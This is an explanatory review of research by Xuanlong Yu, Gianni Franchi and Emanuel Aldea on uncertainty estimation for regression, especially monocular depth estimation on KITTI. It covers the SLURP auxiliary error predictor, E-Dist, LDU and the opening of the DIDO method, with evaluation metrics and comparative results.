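# Gianni Franchi and Xuanlong Yu on Uncertainty in Regression and Monocular Depth Estimation

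## Why a depth network needs an uncertainty estimate, and how the estimate is scored

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates how far a model's predictions can be trusted. Between 2021 and 2024, Xuanlong Yu, Gianni Franchi and Emanuel Aldea developed such methods for regression, which predicts a number, such as a distance or a person's age, instead of a category. Their main test case was monocular depth estimation, in which a neural network takes a single photograph and predicts the distance of every pixel. The work grew out of Yu's doctorate at two laboratories near Paris, SATIE at Paris-Saclay University and U2IS at the engineering school ENSTA Paris. The slides for the thesis defence on 11 December 2023, *Uncertainty quantification for vision regression tasks* (Yu, 2023), list Aldea as director and Franchi as co-supervisor.

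In *SLURP*, Yu, Franchi and Aldea (2021) introduced a second network that learns the errors of a first one. They gave two reasons for the research. The first was that a lack of reliability and interpretability is mainly what keeps neural networks out of critical uses. The second was that researchers had given regression less attention than classification, whose outputs have a simpler, standard form, even though computer vision has many regression problems.

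Driving is the usual example of a critical use. Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation* that a wrong distance to a pedestrian or another vehicle could have dramatic consequences. Kendall and Gal (2017) open *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* with the first death involving an assisted driving system, in May 2016, when the perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. If it had assigned high uncertainty to that reading, the rest of the system might have made a better decision.

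A classifier's output already gives a rough hint of its uncertainty. A classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses ends in a function called softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Outputs of 0.98 and 0.40 for "dog" may lead to the same answer, but the second suggests less certainty. However, Kendall and Gal warn that these outputs do not necessarily capture what the model has failed to learn.

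An ordinary regression network outputs a prediction without an estimate of its uncertainty. It can output 20 m for both a car in full sun and a smudge in the fog, with nothing to indicate that the second prediction is likely to be less reliable. This is a result of how the network is trained. Yu, Franchi and colleagues (2023), in *Discretization-Induced Dirichlet Posterior for Robust Uncertainty Quantification on Regression*, note that minimizing squared error amounts to assuming Gaussian noise of the same size on every example. Under that assumption, the prediction is the only output that affects the training objective, so the network never has to produce anything that varies with the difficulty of the input.

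Estimating depth from one image is ill-posed, meaning that the image does not determine the depth, so errors are bound to occur. *From Big to Small* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2019) notes that infinitely many three-dimensional scenes can project to the same picture. For example, an object twice as large and twice as far away covers the same pixels. A network must rely on cues learned from training images, such as perspective, texture and the usual size of cars, and those cues sometimes mislead.

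### Two kinds of uncertainty

Kendall and Gal distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. For example, a photograph of a featureless wall gives few clues to its distance, however many walls the network has trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data could reduce it. In their depth experiments, the aleatoric estimate was high for distant points, reflective surfaces and the edges where one object hides another. The epistemic estimate rose for things that were rare in the training set, such as people.

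They also tested whether the two kinds of uncertainty behave as their definitions require. They trained a depth network on a quarter, half and all of the training images in Make3D, a small dataset with laser-measured depth. The average epistemic variance on the test images fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. They then gave the fully trained network indoor scenes from another dataset, NYUv2. These scenes were out-of-distribution, meaning of a kind absent from the training data. Epistemic variance rose to 4.87, but aleatoric variance was 0.461, slightly lower than on the Make3D test images, so someone relying only on the aleatoric estimate would have judged the unfamiliar rooms no riskier than ordinary test images.

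In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate. On familiar data the two estimates ranked pixels in much the same way, and Kendall and Gal suspect that when a network models only one kind, its estimate partly captures the other too.

### KITTI and BTS

Most of the depth experiments by Yu, Franchi and Aldea use KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes with depth measured by a laser scanner. Uhrig, Schneider and colleagues (2017), in *Sparsity Invariant CNNs*, found that a raw scan gives depth for only 4.0% of the pixels in an image. They overlaid 11 scans, which raised coverage to 30.2% but introduced many false depths from moving objects. They then removed the points that disagreed with a depth map computed from two cameras, which left depth for 16.1% of the pixels in 93,000 images.

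About five pixels in six have no measured depth. These gaps are systematic, since the measurements lie only in the lower half of the image and the sky never returns a laser pulse. Training skips the unmeasured pixels, but the network still outputs a depth for each of them, with no measurement to check it against.

In this literature, the "main task model", or main model, is the trained network whose predictions are being assessed. Here it is BTS, named after the title *From Big to Small*. BTS compresses the photograph into a coarse grid of features, then rebuilds a full-size depth map. At three stages of the rebuilding, it treats each small patch of the scene as a flat plane, described by four numbers instead of one depth per pixel. BTS was among the most accurate depth networks when the SLURP paper appeared.

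Two measures of accuracy matter in what follows. Write d for the true depth of a pixel and d̂ for the predicted depth.

- RMSE, the root mean square error, is the square root of the average of (d̂ − d)². Its unit is the metre, and a few large errors dominate it.
- Absolute relative error, or AbsRel, is the average of |d̂ − d| / d. An error of 2 m counts as 0.20 at a distance of 10 m and as 0.04 at 50 m.

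On the standard KITTI test images, with distances up to 80 m, Lee and colleagues report an RMSE of 2.798 m and an AbsRel of 0.060 for the version of BTS that Yu, Franchi and Aldea later used. When Yu and colleagues ran the KITTI-trained BTS on Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, the RMSE rose to 18.9 m and the AbsRel to 0.963, so the typical error was nearly as large as the distance itself. They attribute this to KITTI's ground truth, which is sparse and covers only half the image, and to the more complicated scenes in Cityscapes. BTS outputs a complete depth map in both cases, with no indication that the Cityscapes predictions are much less accurate.

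### The methods available in 2021

The cheapest standard remedy is to have the network predict a variance σ² next to each depth, as though the true depth came from a Gaussian distribution centred on the prediction. Training then minimizes, averaged over pixels,

(d − d̂)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

The first term shrinks as σ² grows, so a large variance reduces the penalty for a large error. The second term grows with σ², which keeps the network from assigning a large variance to every pixel. For a pixel with an error of 4 m, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 8 and a variance of 100 gives 2.38. The loss reaches its minimum of 1.89 at a variance of 16, which is the squared error. The network thus learns the expected size of its errors without any labels for uncertainty. Kendall and Gal measured a negligible increase in computing time. But the estimate is aleatoric, so it does not detect unfamiliar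 scenes, as their NYUv2 test showed.

MC-Dropout estimates the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training to prevent overfitting. MC-Dropout leaves it on afterwards, runs the same image through the network several times, and takes the spread of the outputs as uncertainty. It needs no extra parameters, but the repeated runs can take considerable time. Kendall and Gal used 50 runs, which for their type of network often meant a fiftyfold slowdown. The network's designer also has to decide how many dropout layers to add and where, and a poor choice reduces accuracy. In the BTS experiments of Yu and colleagues, the RMSE rose from 2.798 to 2.902 m.

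Deep ensembles replace the repeated runs with separately trained networks. Each network starts from different random weights and reaches a different solution, and the disagreement between them is the epistemic estimate. If the networks also predict variances, the total is the variance of their predictions plus the average of their predicted variances. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) cautions that an ensemble is not truly Bayesian, since its members are samples of separate local optima, but can roughly approximate a Bayesian method. Ensembles also improve depth accuracy. Averaging three BTS networks reduced the RMSE to 2.688 m. However, three networks need three times the resources of one. In *On Monocular Depth Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification using Classification Approaches for Regression*, Yu, Franchi and Aldea (2022) timed one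 training step per image at 379 ms for a single BTS and 1,137 ms for an ensemble of three.

The SLURP paper compares what the methods cost in use with BTS, on one graphics card:

| Method | What runs for each image | Parameters | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance prediction | BTS plus an identical network for the variance | 94 million | 98 ms |
| MC-Dropout | BTS with dropout, 8 times | 47 million | 386 ms |
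| Deep ensemble | 3 pairs of depth and variance networks | 282 million | 286 ms |

The variance method needs a second network because training one BTS to predict both depth and variance proved unstable. MC-Dropout takes 386 ms, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 5 m. All three methods also require altering or retraining the depth network, or training more copies of it, which is awkward for anyone who wants to keep a finished network unchanged.

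### Scoring an uncertainty estimate

No dataset contains a true uncertainty for each pixel, but datasets do contain a true depth wherever the laser reached, so the network's error can be calculated there. Researchers therefore usually test whether the estimated uncertainty is high at the pixels where the error is large.

A sparsification curve shows whether the pixels with high uncertainty are also the ones with large errors. It plots the average error of the remaining pixels as those with the highest uncertainty are removed, a few percent at a time. If the uncertainty estimate is good, the curve falls. For a second, "oracle" curve, pixels are removed in order of their true errors, largest first, so it falls as fast as possible. The area between the two curves is called the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), and lower is better.

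Suppose four pixels have errors of 4, 3, 2 and 1 m, and an estimator ranks them correctly except that it swaps the two worst. It then removes the pixel with the 3 m error first.

| Pixels removed | Mean error left, true order (m) | Mean error left, estimator's order (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The curves differ at one point, by 0.33. With the removed share of pixels on the horizontal axis, the gap is a triangle with a base of 0.5 and a height of 0.33, so its area is about 0.083. If an estimator ranked the pixels exactly backwards, the average errors would be 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, and the gap's area would be 1.125. Real tests usually use RMSE or AbsRel as the average, which gives two scores, AUSE-RMSE and AUSE-AbsRel.

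AUSE depends only on the order of the uncertainties. Uncertainties of 4, 3, 2 and 1 cm for the four pixels would give a perfect score of zero, although each is a hundred times too small. This does no harm when the uncertainties are used only to choose which pixels to discard, but a braking system also needs the size of the likely error. A low AUSE doesn't show whether an obstacle's estimated distance of 20 m is accurate to within 1 m or 8 m. For this reason, *MonoProb* (2023), a later depth method, introduces new metrics that measure the absolute quality of the uncertainty. Because the laser data are sparse, AUSE also covers only the measured pixels, so a confident but meaningless depth in the sky doesn't affect the score.

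An estimator with a seemingly low AUSE may also do no better than chance. Poggi and colleagues therefore report the area between the estimator's curve and the flat line that random removal would give, called the area under the random gain (AURG). For an ensemble of eight depth networks trained on video from a single moving camera, the AURG for RMSE was −0.743, so removing pixels at random would have worked better than removing those where the networks disagreed most. The same method scored +0.964 when trained on stereo pairs, so how well disagreement between networks indicates error varies with the setting.

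AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires dividing the pixels into two groups. Yu and colleagues count a depth as reliable if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, so if the true depth is 20 m, any estimate between 16 and 25 m is reliable. AUROC is then the chance that a randomly chosen unreliable pixel has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen reliable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the pixels with errors of 4 and 3 m in the four-pixel example are the unreliable ones, the estimator that swapped them still scores 1, because both rank above the other two. An estimator that swapped the 3 m and 2 m pixels would rank three of the four pairs of unreliable and reliable pixels correctly and score 0.75. The same measure works for unfamiliar input, with pixels from unfamiliar images in place of the unreliable ones. The 2023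 paper calls it AUC and gives it in percent.

AUROC values have a fixed scale, although their meaning depends on the choice of groups. AUSE values have no fixed scale, so they can be compared only with others in the same table. For SLURP on the ordinary KITTI test images, with BTS as the main model, the 2021 paper reports an AUSE-RMSE of 1.68 and an AUSE-AbsRel of 4.36, while the 2023 paper by Yu and colleagues reports 0.204 and 0.013. Both papers remove 5% of the pixels at a time, so the step size cannot explain the differences. An average relative error of 0.060 could hardly produce an area of 4.36 without rescaling, which suggests that the 2021 paper rescaled its curves; it does describe its per-image score as "standardized". The 2022 paper by Yu and colleagues, which removes 1% at a time, reports 0.460 for MC-Dropout on BTS, where the 2021 paper reports 8.14. Across these comparisons,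 the 2021 values are from about 8 to more than 300 times as large as the later ones, so no single factor converts one paper's numbers into another's.

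## 2021: SLURP, a second network that learns the first one's errors

SLURP (Side Learning Uncertainty for Regression Problems) adds a second network, called an auxiliary uncertainty estimator, to a trained depth network. The second network takes the photograph and the predicted depth map and outputs the likely size of the error at each pixel. The depth network itself does not change, so its predictions stay as accurate as before.

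### Earlier error predictors

Before SLURP, Corbière, Thome and colleagues had trained a network called ConfidNet to predict a classifier's mistakes, in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019). A classifier's highest softmax output is often large even when its answer is wrong. The output for the correct class is a better guide to whether the answer is right. The classifier must be right if that output is above 1/2 and wrong if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. But the correct class is unknown when the classifier is in use, so ConfidNet learns to predict that output from the classifier's internal features. The researchers first trained ConfidNet's own layers, with the classifier frozen, and then trained a separate copy of the classifier's feature extractor.

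Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, wanted the epistemic part of the error specifically. If μ(x) is the true average outcome for an input x and σ²(x) is the noise around it, the expected squared error of a prediction f(x) is

σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))².

Only the second term can shrink with more data or a better model. DEUP trains an error predictor for the whole sum and subtracts a separate estimate of the noise. The predictor learns from errors on examples that the main model did not train on. When the main model keeps acquiring new data, the predictor can also receive extra features, such as an estimate of the density of training data around the input.

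SLURP keeps the frozen main model and the error predictor. Yu and colleagues objected that ConfidNet handles only classification and needs a second round of training, and that DEUP requires three models. SLURP trains one auxiliary network in a single round, on the same images as the main model, and predicts a full map of errors. However, Lahlou and colleagues warn that a predictor trained on the main model's training errors will generally underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

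### From photograph to error map

With BTS as the main model, the procedure is as follows.

1. BTS trains on depth in the usual way, and its weights are then frozen.
2. Two encoders turn the photograph and the predicted depth map into grids of features at five resolutions. The photograph's encoder is the frozen one from BTS. The depth map gets a new encoder of the same type, DenseNet161.
3. At each resolution, starting with the coarsest, SLURP joins the two sets of features and compresses them. A "context block" then applies filters of different reach, which combine information from a pixel's close neighbours and from farther away, and outputs a rough error map. An enlarged copy of that map is an extra input at the next finer resolution.
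4. A last layer adds up the five maps, enlarged to full size, with learned weights. A sigmoid function then turns each pixel's value into a number between 0 and 1.

The auxiliary network trained for 8 passes through the KITTI training images, while the separate variance network that the paper compares it with trained for 50.

The two inputs reflect where depth networks go wrong. Yu and colleagues examined error maps and found errors along the edges of regions in the predicted depth map, and in difficult areas that the prediction missed, such as small or distant objects and places where one object hides another. The edges are visible in the depth map, but if the network misses a pole, the map shows only the background behind it, and the pole is visible only in the photograph.

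Bramlage and Curio (2025), in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, chose the same two inputs for different reasons. An estimator needs the original input to learn noise that varies with it, and in their small test problem, an estimator that received only the prediction failed to learn that noise. The prediction contains information about the main model's weaknesses. They tested this by giving the estimator clean images paired with depth maps computed from distorted ones. The worse the main model performed on a type of distortion, the better the estimator generally detected it, even though the distortion wasn't visible in the clean images.

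### The training target

For a pixel with true depth d and predicted depth d̂, the auxiliary network's target is

t = tanh(λ|d̂ − d|).

The function tanh rises almost in a straight line from 0 and then flattens out below 1, so no error can produce a target above 1. For depth, the paper sets λ to 0.0125. With errors in metres, an error of 2 m becomes 0.025, 10 m becomes 0.124, 40 m becomes 0.46 and 80 m becomes 0.76. The curve stays within 1% of a straight line up to 10 m, so tanh mostly reduces the targets for rare, very large errors. The target for an 80 m error is about 30 times that for a 2 m error, instead of 40 times.

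If p is the network's output for the pixel, training minimizes the binary cross-entropy

L = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p).

This loss is usually used for yes-or-no classification, but it also works when t is a fraction, because its derivative with respect to p, (p − t) / (p(1 − p)), is zero only at p = t. Pixels that look the same to the network can have different errors. Because L is linear in t, averaging the loss over those pixels replaces t by its mean, so the best output is the expected squashed error. If the error at such pixels is 2 m half the time and 40 m the other half, the best output is 0.24, which converts back to about 20 m, close to the true average of 21 m. SLURP's output could therefore in principle serve as an estimate in metres, but the paper's depth tests check only the ranking of pixels.

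Cross-entropy also suits the distribution of errors, in which most pixels have small errors and a few have large ones. Yu and colleagues argue that squared error lets the large ones dominate training. Under cross-entropy, an output that is off by 0.01 adds roughly ten times as much to the loss when the target is 0.025 as when it is 0.46, so training pushes the network to predict the many small errors accurately.

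### Results on depth

On the ordinary KITTI test images, SLURP ranks pixels about as well as a deep ensemble of three networks:

| Method | AUSE-RMSE | AUSE-AbsRel | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-Dropout | 8.14 | 9.48 | 0.686 |
| Variance prediction | 1.89 | 4.59 | 0.882 |
| ConfidNet, adapted to regression | 1.76 | 4.24 | 0.892 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.68 | 4.32 | 0.897 |
| SLURP | 1.68 | 4.36 | 0.895 |

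The paper does not report how much results vary across repeated training runs, so the small gaps among the last three rows mean little. The methods differ more clearly in running time and size. BTS and SLURP together take 88 ms per image and have 87 million parameters, less than a third of the ensemble's time and size. The adapted ConfidNet takes 106 ms and has 95 million parameters, partly because it does not reuse the frozen encoder. Three plain BTS networks take 144 ms, or 48 ms each, which suggests SLURP adds about 40 ms to a single prediction.

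An independent comparison supports the result on familiar data. In *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Xiang, Barnes and colleagues (2023) retrained SLURP from its published code on KITTI and on the indoor dataset NYUv2. They argue that a more accurate depth network can get a lower AUSE without a better uncertainty estimate, so they also report Spearman's rank correlation between uncertainty and error, where 1 means identical order. SLURP had the highest correlation on both datasets, 0.70 on KITTI and 0.34 on NYUv2.

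Their own method derives uncertainty from the depth network's internal features and trains the network so that the uncertainties follow the order of the errors. With the same type of encoder, it had a better AUSE-RMSE than SLURP on KITTI (0.235 against 0.266) but a slightly lower correlation (0.68). Its depth network was also more accurate, with an RMSE of 2.55 m against 2.95 m, so by their own argument the AUSE lead may not come from better uncertainty. It is much faster, taking 19 ms per image on their hardware against 40 ms for SLURP, but it requires training the depth network in a particular way, which SLURP avoids.

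### Rain and fog

Yu and colleagues describe SLURP as "clearly more robust against strong input perturbations". To test this, they fine-tuned all the models on Cityscapes, then ran them on versions of its test images with rain or fog at three levels of severity.

In rain, SLURP had the best AUSE-AbsRel and AUROC at every level. In the heaviest rain, its AUROC was 0.801, against 0.767 for the ensemble. On AUSE-RMSE, the ensemble matched SLURP and then overtook it as the rain got heavier, with 3.28 against 3.41 at the heaviest level. In fog, the ensemble had a slightly higher AUROC than SLURP at every level, for example 0.863 against 0.857 at the highest, and ConfidNet had a marginally better AUSE-AbsRel than SLURP. The claim of robustness therefore holds only for AUSE-AbsRel and AUROC in rain. Even there, SLURP's AUROC rose a little as the rain got heavier, from 0.788 to 0.801, so the severity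 levels do not show how the method degrades.

*Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reprints SLURP's scores with the rain and fog labels swapped, so one of the two papers must have mislabelled them. Yu kept the original labels in the 2023 defence slides.

### Optical flow and ablations

The paper also applies SLURP to optical flow, the task of predicting how far each pixel moves between two video frames. The main model was FlowNetS, trained on the synthetic FlyingChairs dataset. The scores are AUSE, computed on the distance between the predicted and true motion, and lower is better. On FlyingChairs test images, a lighter version of SLURP scored best with 1.16, followed by the full version with 1.20 and the ensemble with 1.26. On real driving scenes from KITTI, the ensemble did better than SLURP, scoring 3.45 against 4.69.

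SLURP's computational advantage mostly disappears with FlowNetS. FlowNetS mixes both frames in its encoder, so SLURP needs two new encoders. The full version takes 76 ms, compared with 66 ms for the ensemble. The light version takes 65 ms and has about half as many parameters as the ensemble.

Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the depth version one at a time. The choice of loss made little difference on KITTI, where squared error gave an AUSE-RMSE of 1.74 and cross-entropy 1.68. The difference was large after fine-tuning on Cityscapes, where squared error gave 4.77 and cross-entropy 3.05.

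Adding the photograph to the depth map improved AUSE-RMSE only slightly on KITTI, from 1.76 to 1.68. The photograph alone scored 1.84. On the fine-tuned Cityscapes model, adding the photograph helped more, lowering the score from 3.45 to 3.05. In rain, the depth map alone did slightly better than both inputs together on AUSE-AbsRel and AUROC. The scores may understate the photograph's value because they exclude the sky, where the example maps show that it adds high uncertainty.

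### Unfamiliar scenes

SLURP had its worst result when Yu and colleagues tested the KITTI-trained models on Cityscapes without fine-tuning. Its AUROC was 0.400, worse than guessing. The depth model also failed, with only 18% of its predictions within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. The other methods did poorly too, with AUROCs of 0.386 for the variance network, 0.501 for the ensemble and 0.519 for ConfidNet.

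When the predicted depth is wrong at four pixels in five, the most useful warning would be that the whole depth map is unreliable. AUROC and AUSE can't show whether SLURP gave that warning, because they only measure how well its uncertainty estimates rank the Cityscapes pixels against one another.

There is no general reason to expect the predicted error to rise on unfamiliar input. The loss constrains the auxiliary network's output only on images like those in its training set. On other images, the output depends on how the network extrapolates, and it can be low. The depth map may not help. If BTS gets the scale of a new scene wrong by a factor of two, the map may still have clean edges and a plausible layout, like the maps that had small errors during training. In the ablation on Cityscapes, the depth map alone gave an AUROC of 0.446, and adding the photograph made the result worse.

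Ensembles and MC-Dropout use a different source of information, the differences between their members' predictions, which can appear even on inputs absent from the training data. In a one-dimensional test in the SLURP paper, with training points between −7 and 7 and test points between −10 and 10, plain ensembles and MC-Dropout gave good uncertainty estimates outside the training range but showed little uncertainty within it. The ensemble's score of 0.501 on Cityscapes shows that these differences can also be a poor guide to uncertainty.

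SLURP also has few mistakes to learn from, because it trains on images that BTS has already fitted. Qu and colleagues found that 99.8% of the predictions on the KITTI training set counted as correct. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) similarly warns that auxiliary networks for classifiers may fail when the main model makes few or no training errors. Held-out data, as in DEUP, would provide errors more like those on new data, but not necessarily more of them. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data, it detected errors less well on five of six benchmarks. The exception was CIFAR-100, where the classifier was right on 96% of the training images but only 66% of the held-out ones.

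Qu and colleagues kept SLURP's network and changed how it trains. At each step they draw two batches chosen to differ in either the share of correct predictions or the visual style of the images. They make a trial update on the first batch, measure the loss on the second, and adjust the network to do well on both. This favours learning that carries over from one kind of data to another. On KITTI, AUROC and AUSE-RMSE barely changed, while AUSE-AbsRel improved from 4.36 to 3.62. On Cityscapes without fine-tuning, AUROC rose from 0.400 to 0.601, while simpler remedies, such as resampling the data and blending training images, reached only 0.431. So part of SLURP's failure came from its training rather than its design, although 0.601 is still a weak score.

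Bramlage and Curio's estimator had a similar weakness. On ordinary NYUv2 images, its uncertainty estimates tracked the errors more closely than a five-network ensemble's did. On mirrored images, it underestimated the errors and detected the unfamiliar input with an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.97 for the ensemble. Adding blurred and recoloured images to its training data made detection much better. In another test, adding mirrored images raised the AUROC for unfamiliar street scenes from about 0.6 to 0.99. An error predictor can thus learn to flag unfamiliar input if its training data include enough cases where the main model performs poorly.

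The 2021 paper treats SLURP's output as total uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic together. In the later defence slides, Yu labelled it aleatoric only.

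## 2022 to 2023: from sorting depths into classes to sorting errors into classes

SLURP estimates errors from outside the depth network. In 2022, Yu and colleagues studied depth networks whose own output contains information about uncertainty. These networks treat depth estimation as classification. They divide the range of possible distances into intervals and output a probability for each one. The paper compares seven published versions, whose designers had mostly reported gains in accuracy. Only Gengshan Yang, Peiyun Hu and Deva Ramanan had evaluated their version's uncertainty.

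### Depth as classification

Six of the seven versions fix the intervals in advance, with equal widths on a logarithmic scale. With 80 intervals between 1 and 80 m, each is about 5.6% wider than the one before, so an interval near 10 m covers about 0.55 m and one near 50 m about 2.7 m. The seventh, AdaBins, predicts a new set of intervals for every image.

The simplest training target is 1 for the interval that contains the true depth and 0 for all others, with cross-entropy as the loss. This loss depends only on the probability of the correct interval, so for a pixel at 20 m, it penalizes probability placed on 21 m as much as probability placed on 70 m. Several versions use softer targets, which peak at the true depth and fall off on both sides. The target drops to half its peak at 1.24 times the true depth in the version by Yang and his co-authors, and at 2.3 times the true depth in another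 version, SORN.

The probabilities must then be converted back into a distance. Taking the midpoint of the most probable interval works, but it limits the depth to a fixed set of values. An average over all the intervals, weighted by probability, gives a continuous value. With logarithmic intervals, the average applies to the logarithms of the depths, so equal probabilities at 10 m and 50 m give 22.4 m instead of 30 m.

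### Expectation of Distance

The usual measure of a classifier's uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the probability of class k. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The formula does not include the depths that the classes represent, so a prediction split equally between 10 m and 11 m has the same entropy, 0.69, as one split equally between 10 m and 50 m.

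Yu and colleagues proposed a measure that includes the distances, which they named Expectation of Distance, or E-Dist:

E-Dist = Σ p_k (d_k − d̂)².

Here d_k is the depth at the centre of interval k and d̂ is the final prediction. If d̂ is the ordinary mean, E-Dist is the variance of the predicted distribution. The pair at 10 m and 11 m then scores 0.25, and the pair at 10 m and 50 m scores 400. With the logarithmic average, the second score is about 458. Calculating E-Dist needs only one run of the network.

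The best result on KITTI with BTS came from the version by Yang and his co-authors, with 128 classes:

| Uncertainty measure | AUSE-RMSE | AUSE-AbsRel |
|---|---|---|
| E-Dist | 0.094 | 0.256 |
| Entropy | 0.145 | 0.219 |
| 1 minus the highest probability | 0.141 | 0.232 |
| Variance of three ordinary BTS networks | 0.165 | 0.261 |

On BTS, with each version's original number of classes, E-Dist had a better AUSE-RMSE than entropy in six of the seven versions and than the ensemble in four. The largest improvement over entropy was for SORN, where AUSE-RMSE fell from 1.394 to 0.157. SORN's broad targets train the network to spread its probabilities widely even where the depth is clear, which makes entropy a poor measure of uncertainty.

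Entropy did better on relative error than on RMSE in the table above, though E-Dist still beat it in five of the seven versions. The unit of E-Dist may explain part of this. The same spread over logarithmic intervals gives an E-Dist 25 times as large at 50 m as at 10 m, so distant pixels tend to rank as uncertain whatever the shape of their distribution. Errors in metres also tend to grow with distance, which favours E-Dist on RMSE, whereas relative error is divided by distance. The paper doesn't compare E-Dist with a plain ranking by predicted depth, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from distance alone.

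Classification also made the depths less accurate. Ordinary BTS had an RMSE of 2.798 m and an AbsRel of 0.060. The classification version with the best uncertainty had 2.897 m and 0.065, and DORN, which had the lowest RMSE of the classification versions, had 2.802 m and 0.069. All seven were trained with BTS's settings, which Yu and colleagues suspect suited some of them badly.

In other fields, turning regression into classification often improves accuracy. *Regression as Classification* (2022) calls this the "binning phenomenon" and lists age estimation, pose estimation and reinforcement learning as examples. The gain is surprising because cross-entropy does not account for the distance between classes. *Building Bridges between Regression, Clustering, and Classification* (Stewart, Bach and Berthet, 2025) describes its cause as still an open problem. One possible explanation is that training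 with squared error can settle on solutions that underfit the data.

Hard intervals also lose information, since every value within an interval gets the same label. Stewart and his co-authors therefore spread each target over several classes, with more weight on the nearer ones, and let the network learn the classes during training. Across eight datasets, the fully learned version improved on squared-error training by 25% on average. *Beyond Binning*, by Stewart, Bach and Berthet, later reported a 30% lower mean absolute error on 5.1 million street images labelled with their locations. These are gains in accuracy, and the BTS results show that they don't always occur.

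Xiang and colleagues instead addressed the weakness of entropy during training. They trained their classification networks so that entropy, their measure of uncertainty, followed the order of the errors, and they used soft targets concentrated around the true depth.

Franchi and Yu led two other joint works in 2022. *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty* (LDU; Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) changes the main model itself. LDU adds a layer of learned prototypes, which are reference points among the network's internal features. The layer measures how similar an input's features are to each prototype, and both the depth output and a small error predictor use those similarities. On KITTI with BTS, LDU matched a deep ensemble's AUSE-RMSE of 0.08 and took 45 ms per image instead of 133 ms. MC-Dropout has the same scores in this paper as in the classification paper, so the scales probably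 match. If so, E-Dist's best result of 0.094 is worse than that of this stronger ensemble. *MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of 10,413 synthetic driving images. The training images show only normal weather and omit nine kinds of object, including trains and bears, while separate test sets add bad weather, unfamiliar objects or both. The RMSE of the depth network NeWCRFs rose from 3.36 m on normal test images to 6.99 m in the most severe weather.

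### Why long-tailed errors defeat evidential regression

The 2023 paper introduced DIDO, short for Discretization-Induced Dirichlet Posterior. Yu's defence slides compare four methods by whether they keep the main model frozen and whether they use classes. SLURP only keeps the model frozen, E-Dist only uses classes, and LDU does neither. DIDO does both, but it sorts errors, rather than depths, into classes. It is meant to flag unfamiliar input, where SLURP had failed, without training on any unfamiliar examples.

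An existing candidate for this job was evidential regression, which Alexander Amini and colleagues introduced in 2020. An ordinary variance network outputs one Gaussian distribution for each depth. An evidential network outputs the parameters of a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which is a distribution over many possible Gaussians. Two of its parameters, ν and α, act like counts of observations that support the estimate. If these counts, the evidence, are high, the distribution concentrates on a narrow range of Gaussians and epistemic uncertainty is low. Training combines a term for how well the Gaussians fit the data with a penalty on evidence,

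|d − d̂| (2ν + α),

so that large errors push the evidence down.

Yu and colleagues argue that this penalty works poorly in an auxiliary network because the main model's errors have a long tail of rare, very large values. With the paper's weight of 0.01, the penalty on 100 units of evidence is 0.1 for an error of 0.1 m and 10 for an error of 10 m. At most pixels the penalty is too small to limit the evidence much, so the network tends to output high evidence for most data and has few examples of low evidence to learn from.

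### Two estimators

Yu and colleagues estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, with an auxiliary estimator for each. The aleatoric estimator learns the numerical size of the errors, while the epistemic estimator, DIDO, learns only which class an error belongs to. For depth, both use SLURP's network with new output layers, and they can share encoders or have their own. Training minimizes the sum of their losses while the main model stays frozen.

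For the aleatoric estimator, the paper replaces the Gaussian distribution with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. With σ as the estimator's output, the loss for one pixel is

log(2σ) + |d − d̂| / σ.

For a single error, the loss is lowest at σ = |d − d̂|. For pixels that look the same to the network but have different errors, the best σ is their mean absolute error, which is 21 m for the earlier mix of 2 m and 40 m errors. The Gaussian loss would give a standard deviation of 28 m, because squaring the errors gives more weight to the large one. The paper's reason for the change is that it makes the estimates more robust to corrupted images.

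### From error classes to a Dirichlet distribution

To train DIDO, Yu and colleagues sort the errors of each image from smallest to largest and divide them into K classes of equal size. Each pixel's target is the number of its class. For example, if K is 4 and an image has eight measured pixels with errors of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 3 and 25 m, the first two errors form class 1, the next two form class 2, and so on. The errors of 3 m and 25 m are both in class 4, so the 25 m error has no extra influence. Sorting values into classes loses information, which is a problem when classifying depths but matters less here, because the other estimator handles the sizes of the errors.

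The classes are relative to the image, so they would stay the same if every error in the example were ten times as large. A class label therefore can't show whether the main model did badly on the image as a whole; only the amount of evidence can. For tasks with one prediction per image, such as age estimation, the method sorts the errors across the whole dataset instead.

The paper justifies the link to epistemic uncertainty with a Bayesian argument. Epistemic uncertainty normally means uncertainty about the network's weights. A frozen main model has a single set of weights and gives a single depth for each pixel, so what remains uncertain is how its errors are distributed. With σ² as the variance of the error, x as the image and D as the training data, the prediction becomes

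p(d | x, D) ≈ ∫ p(d | x, σ²) p(σ² | D) dσ².

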